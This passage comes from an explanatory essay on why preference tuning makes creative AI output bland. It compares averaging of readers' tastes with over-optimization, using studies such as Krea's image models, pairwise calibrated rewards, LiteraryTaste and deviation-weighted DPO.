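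Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. In Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about metaphors. Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' metaphors for time and saw two clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to. In the original data, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, with dozens of other comparisons making up the rest. This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied, since 90% of answers sharing one comparison is more concentrated than an even split between two.

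Time drew some of the least varied answers among the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models. Rewording the request helped a little. When they told a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about a third of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably rise.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Humans have called time a river since antiquity, and if most people asked for a metaphor would do the same, the models may just be reproducing what people say. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Similarity among finished models also doesn't favor any one explanation of bland writing, because it doesn't show how similar the models were before tuning.

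When researchers have human answers for comparison, they sometimes find that models vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared pairs of solutions to the same programming problem from each of four instruction-tuned models. Depending on the model, the paired solutions were on average 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar as two human solutions, so at least one model varied more than people did. On survey questions, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. Fiction can also vary too much before tuning, as OLMo's base model shows with its sixfold variety of style.

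The same paper cites Karouzos and colleagues, who found that model families lose most of their variety at different stages, some during imitation training and others during direct preference optimization. Tulu's poems lost most of their variety before preference training, while preference training caused most of the narrowing among OLMo's continuations of a single opening. Each result may be typical of its own model family, so a cause found in one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

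## What happens when the reward is changed

Several teams have tried to make creative models less bland by changing how they train them, and each attempt also tests an explanation for the blandness. If averaging is the cause, training on readers who share a taste, or separating readers whose tastes differ, should bring back distinctive work. If strong optimization is the cause, rewarding variety or optimizing less should help, even with the same readers. If readers share a liking for familiar work, training on any one group of them would still produce it.

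In the earlier example of four works and two equal camps, the compromise M ranked above the polarizing works A and B in comparisons, and the weak compromise W ranked last. The table shows what a tuned model would then write if the base model is equally likely to write each work.

| Training | A | M | W | B | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps, β at 0.1 | 0.5% | 99% | almost never | 0.5% | 6.0 |
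| Both camps, β at 1 | 23% | 40% | 14% | 23% | 6.3 |
| Camp 1 only, β at 0.1 | almost always | almost never | almost never | almost never | 7.0 |

Polarizing work returns in both the second and third rows, so greater variety alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Weaker optimization also brings back W, which nobody prefers to M, and M remains the most common work. Training on camp 1 produces the same polarizing work every time, and camp 2 rates it 4. A separate model for each camp would give every reader a work they rate 10. A useful test therefore has to measure readers' disagreement as well as variety.

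### Labels from people who share a taste

Krea tried using a narrower group of judges to train FLUX.1 Krea [dev], an image model it released in 2025 with FLUX developer Black Forest Labs. It wanted to get rid of the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and dull compositions. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's technical report, Krea started from a model without preference tuning and fine-tuned it on images it hand-picked to suit its own aesthetic, plus some made by its earlier model, Krea 1. It then ran several rounds of preference optimization, using choices from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses and worked toward a definite artistic direction. The process used fewer than a million examples.

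Krea had also tried public preference datasets, which pool many people's choices, and disliked the results. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the same report, mixing tastes led to simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a collapse in color grading, which together bring back the AI look. This fits Krea's argument that merging two people's tastes satisfies neither.

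This is a developer's account of its own product, and it includes no controlled comparison. The public datasets differed from Krea's in whose taste they recorded, but also in how carefully people labeled them and which images those people compared. Krea's model also differed from its rivals' models in its base model and hand-picked images. A controlled test would tune two copies of one base model on the same pairs of images, using labels from like-minded people for one copy and labels from a mixed group for the other.

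Black Forest Labs did run preference tests, and its announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, says that the model beat earlier open models and was about level with the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. A polarizing work draws with a compromise when half of the viewers love it, but two models that everyone likes equally would also draw. The wins are harder to explain by averaging. If pooled votes favor compromises, an opinionated model should do poorly in them, unless its rivals were worse or most viewers dislike the AI look.

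Krea attributes the AI look partly to a cause other than averaging. Many developers choose training images with an automatic scorer, LAION-Aesthetics, which Krea found to favor pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Those biases could produce the AI look even if all viewers had the same taste. The results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author's books are also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning removed clichés as well as narrowing the style.

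Training a model on a narrow taste also makes its output more uniform. Krea deliberately pushed the model toward a smaller range of images, and found that overfitting it to particular styles often worked better. Someone who wants minimalist drawings may find a model tuned to a photographer's taste just as limiting as the AI look, even though its images aren't a compromise between different people's tastes.

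### Reward models that divide as readers do

A developer who doesn't want to pick one taste can try to learn several. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern and Micha were among those who analyzed the voting rules hidden in preference tuning. A year earlier, they had worked on a way to avoid a single score, which Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set out. They train a small set of reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any two outputs, the weights of the reward models that score the first one higher should add up to the share of people who prefer it. If p is that share and p̂ is the total weight, the set is ε-*pairwise calibrated* when

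average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of outputs from the base model.

In the four-work example, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores could match the readers' choices. Two reward models with a weight of ½ each can match them exactly if one ranks the works A, M, W, B and the other ranks them B, M, W, A. A generator tuned to the first would write A and one tuned to the second would write B, so neither would write the compromise, M.

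But a different pair of reward models fits the same choices equally well. One ranks the works A, B, M, W, and the other M, W, B, A. M still beats W every time, and every other pair still splits evenly. Generators tuned to these models would write A and M, so camp 2 would never see B, its favorite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that choices between pairs can't reveal the true mixture of tastes. They aim only to find a set of reward models that matches the splits, and they point out that this doesn't ensure that each output ranks first as often as people would rank it first. This is a serious gap for creative work, because what a tuned model writes depends mostly on which output ranks first.

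In principle, a small set of reward models can closely match how readers split. Suppose k readers, picked at random, each supply one reward model of equal weight. On a pair where a share p of all readers prefer the first output, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With ten readers, that is at most 0.025, or a typical miss of at most about 16 percentage points. Finding a perfect match is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can do it in general, even for a single prompt with every split known exactly.

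Their practical method builds the set one reward model at a time:

1. Record the share of annotators who chose each output, instead of only the majority's choice, and train a reward model to predict these shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the current set's prediction from the recorded share.
3. Train another reward model to predict what is left over, so that it concentrates on the pairs the set gets most wrong.
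4. Add it to the set, readjust all the weights, and repeat from step 2 until the error on new data stops falling.

The method works without annotators' names, but several people have to judge each pair. Halpern and colleagues tested it on four datasets of summaries and general chatbot answers, with between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs. In the largest, the ten "annotators" were scoring models rather than people. In each dataset, two to four reward models matched how annotators split on new prompts better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. The gains tapered off at around six models.

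A model that always sides with the majority is an easy standard to beat at prediction. When people split 63% to 37%, its squared error is 0.37², or about 0.14, while a single Bradley–Terry model that predicted 63% would have no error. The standard makes more sense as a description of a model after tuning, since strong optimization can make the model almost always produce what 63% of people prefer.

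The reward models also ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts in noticeably different orders. Models trained on leftover errors would differ somewhat even if they had learned only noise, but the better match on new prompts suggests they learned more. Halpern and colleagues used each reward model's top-ranked response as a stand-in for a tuned generator's output, so they did not test what full tuning does. None of the data came from fiction.

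For storytelling, Halpern and colleagues suggest picking one of the tuned generators at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. This would make the stories more varied overall, but a horror fan would sometimes get a gentle one. Letting users pick a generator would avoid this. They also prove that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. Doing so would keep out extreme views on sensitive subjects, but in fiction it might also remove unusual tastes, such as a taste for stories narrated by a rope.

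### A reward for each reader

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model can learn one person's taste in writing. Sixty people each read 100 pairs of 150-word passages and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, Reddit stories, poems and workshop stories, and language models had written some of them. The readers' choices agreed only slightly with one another.

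A small model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and with only 15 choices it still reached about 70%. Random choices can be predicted correctly only half the time, so 75.8% accuracy means that at most about 48% of the choices were random. Combined with the low agreement, this is good evidence that people have private tastes in writing, at least while doing the task. The variety of the passages probably made prediction easier. Someone who dislikes Victorian prose is easier to predict when one passage in a pair is Victorian than when the same chatbot wrote both.

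A model trained on everyone's choices together had an accuracy of 67.7%. The personal models scored eight points higher, but they predicted a person's own choices, while the collective model predicted the majority vote on each pair, which came from about three people. The gap therefore doesn't isolate what averaging loses. When 60% of all readers prefer one passage, a majority of three picks it only 65% of the time, so even a perfect model of the population would score 65% on such pairs. A fairer comparison would measure how often the collective model predicts each individual's choices. A language model given none of these data predicted the majority about as well, so general models already seem to capture the shared part of taste.

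Readers' choices were more useful than what they said about their tastes. Their survey answers about genres, reading habits and favorite qualities contained some relevant information, but a model that included those answers didn't necessarily beat one trained on the individual reader's choices.

Chung and colleagues trained only models that judge passages. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to rewrite chapters of existing novels for a particular reader. Its reward model uses the standard comparison loss but receives a description of the reader along with the text, so its score can depend on that reader's taste. The descriptions are profiles that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from Goodreads reviews by 780 people. Gemini also wrote five versions of each chapter and ranked them by how well they fitted each profile. The team then used reinforcement learning to raise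 the rewriting model's score from this reward, with a small penalty for rewrites much longer or shorter than the original.

In a pilot with 10 readers and eight books, changing only the style raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51. Rewrites that also expanded scenes, emotions and relationships between characters reached 4.27. The pilot didn't show readers a chapter enriched for somebody else, so part of the gain may come from richer scenes that anyone would enjoy. The Goodreads reviewers didn't judge the rewrites. Gemini ranked the training examples, so the reward reflects Gemini's idea of what a reviewer would like. If Gemini treats all horror fans alike, the personalized stories will be stereotypes.

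Some personalization needs no new reward. *PREFINE* (2025) revises stories using a simulated critic and a scoring guide made for each user. It cites work by Yunusov and colleagues in which giving a model the reader's name and age made its stories more engaging. Like verbalized sampling, which asks for several stories at once, these methods rely on the variety the tuned model can still produce. *ImageGem* collected data from 57,000 users who had built 242,000 small add-ons to customize an image model's output, which gives a sense of the demand for personalized images. The project also trained better models on those users' pooled preferences, so pooling doesn't always make results worse.

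Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls the result of pooling preferences "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size. Gârbacea describes readers as forming clusters, so that the average falls between them, where there are no readers. The evidence on creative taste suggests many private tastes rather than a few clusters, but personal rewards would help in either case. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles and manipulation among their risks. In fiction the likely harm is milder. A model trained on a reward learned from 15 of a reader's past choices would keep producing what that reader already likes, and might never offer the strange book that would have changed their taste.

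### The same readers, with more weight on unusual stories

Half of the LiteraryTaste team had already tried changing the training objective while leaving the readers alone. In Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, the data are again stories from r/WritingPrompts, and the one with more upvotes in a pair is the winner. Each story has a *deviation*, its average distance in meaning, style or both from the other stories for that prompt. The loss on a pair is then

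−δ_w · log P(y_w ≻ y_l)

where δ_w is the winner's deviation after rescaling, and the rest is the ordinary loss for direct preference optimization. Within a prompt, the smallest δ is zero and the average is 1, so three stories might have weights of 0, 0.75 and 2.25. The model learns nothing from the pairs that the most typical story wins, and a great deal from those that the most unusual one wins.

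This looks like a change to the objective alone, but it also changes how much votes count. Suppose stories like A have a deviation of 2, stories like M have a deviation of 1, and each wins half of the pairs between them. The loss is smallest when the model gives A a winning chance of

(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 67%

so an even split counts as a two-to-one majority for the unusual story, which would draw level with only a third of the wins. In effect, readers who like unusual work get extra votes. A better result could therefore come from correcting the average as much as from preserving variety.

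The team trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their best one, based on Llama 3.1, produced stories almost as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. A reward model trained on the upvotes scored it only slightly below GPT-4o prompted to avoid repeating itself. Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They could answer "hard to decide", so the percentages don't add up to 100.

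| Comparison | Chose the deviation-weighted model | Chose the other model |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o: has the best story | 68% | 24% |
| With GPT-4o: more diverse | 100% | 0% |
| With ordinary training on the same data: has the best story | 50% | 34% |
| With ordinary training on the same data: more diverse | 62% | 26% |

The difference between 50% and 34% was not statistically significant, and the judges' agreement about diversity was poor in the comparison with ordinary training. Still, quality didn't visibly drop except when the team used at most four stories per prompt, which gave too many pairs a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored most of the lost quality but reduced variety somewhat.

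More surprisingly, the ordinary training produced models that were more varied than GPT-4o and the other commercial models, even though it used pooled Reddit votes with no correction for unusual stories. One prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o twice wrote about a self-doubting new king whose beloved reassures him. In one story by the ordinarily trained model, the king murders his wife because of a prophecy. So pooled votes don't always lead to mild stories. Chung and colleagues suggest that the varied human answers to each prompt account for the extra range. The forum may also be a special case, since its members chose to be there and can upvote a story they love while ignoring the rest.

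With deviation weighting, the stories for that prompt included one about a child who discovers a family tradition of hunting sea spirits, one about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and one about a couple with dark secrets who shelter from a storm and think about redemption. The last differs greatly from a story about a nervous king, but its plot is very familiar. Deviation measures a story's distance from the others for the same prompt, so a stock melodrama scores well if the rest are about kings, and the set can become more varied without any one story being bolder.

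*Creative Preference Optimization* comes closer to rewarding boldness by adding signals for novelty and surprise, as well as diversity and quality, to the training objective. A single story can be surprising on its own, so a model could earn the surprise part of the reward without writing a varied set of stories. But a story can surprise all its readers without dividing their opinions. A developer who wanted polarizing work would have to reward disagreement between readers directly, which requires several ratings of each story.

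### A safe style in Krea 2

In 2025 Krea wanted one strong aesthetic, but Lee and colleagues designed its next model, Krea 2, released in 2026, to offer many. AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), an account of a talk by Lee, compares results for the prompt "burning skull". Krea 2 returned four quite different pictures, while an OpenAI model returned four similar orange skulls, all acceptable. Lee attributes the similarity to the pursuit of reliability, because the surest way to draw a person without mistakes is to draw "the most boring average person that exists" in the center of the frame.

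Training can also make pictures bland when viewers don't disagree about taste. If they all hate extra fingers, training will steer the model away from poses in which fingers often go wrong.

The most informative result comes from Krea 2's *prompt expander*, a language model that turns a short request into the detailed description the image model needs. Krea trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding image quality and faithfulness to the request. Lee and colleagues write that such expanders can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". To prevent this, they added a reward for differences among the images produced from one prompt, measured with embeddings. When they tried phasing this reward out during training, variety collapsed quickly once the reward's weight became too small, so they kept it throughout.

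The comparison is within one project and mainly changes the weight on diversity, so it isolates the effect of that change better than the 2025 model isolates the effect of a change in taste. It supports the view that optimization narrows output unless part of the objective counteracts the narrowing. However, Lee and colleagues give no figures, and "safe" is their own description. The diversity reward also can't explain why the favored style was safe, because that depends on what the other rewards scored highly.

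Krea 2 does not clearly count against the averaging account, even though the human choices used in tuning its image model came entirely from in-house annotators, who might be expected to share a taste. Krea trained a general aesthetic score on the preference data from that stage, but the data also included a large number of synthetic pairs. Lee and colleagues describe the expander's own rewards only as measures of image quality and preference. Annotators at the same company can also have quite different tastes, especially when their task is to improve a model meant for every style.

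*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* also blames optimization. It reports that image models trained to raise preference scores often produce a single style or overexposed pictures, and attributes this to optimizing too strongly for a reward model's biases. Few viewers would choose overexposure as a compromise, so the narrowing in that case probably comes from a faulty score. Where the score's bias comes from averaging ratings, weaker optimization would help but wouldn't remove the cause.

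### Changing one thing at a time

None of these projects varied the readers and the objective separately while keeping everything else the same. Krea's 2025 model changed the labels, the images and the starting point together. Deviation weighting changed both how much each vote counted and how varied the output was. The calibrated reward models treated readers separately, but nobody used them to tune a model that writes stories.

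A researcher could get the missing evidence from the 60 readers in the LiteraryTaste study. The researcher would tune copies of one base model on individual readers' reward models, and another copy on the average of all 60, with the same β and prompts. Each copy would also need a second version trained with an added reward for variety. All 60 readers would then rate the stories without knowing which copy wrote them.

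If averaging is the main cause, readers should prefer stories from their own copy to those from the pooled one, and other readers should disagree more about the personal copies' stories. If the cause is a shared liking for the familiar, the personal copies should write nearly the same mild stories as the pooled copy. If optimization causes most of the repetition, both kinds of copy should repeat themselves until the variety reward is added. The ratings would also show whether that reward changes how strongly people feel about a single story, which embeddings cannot measure.
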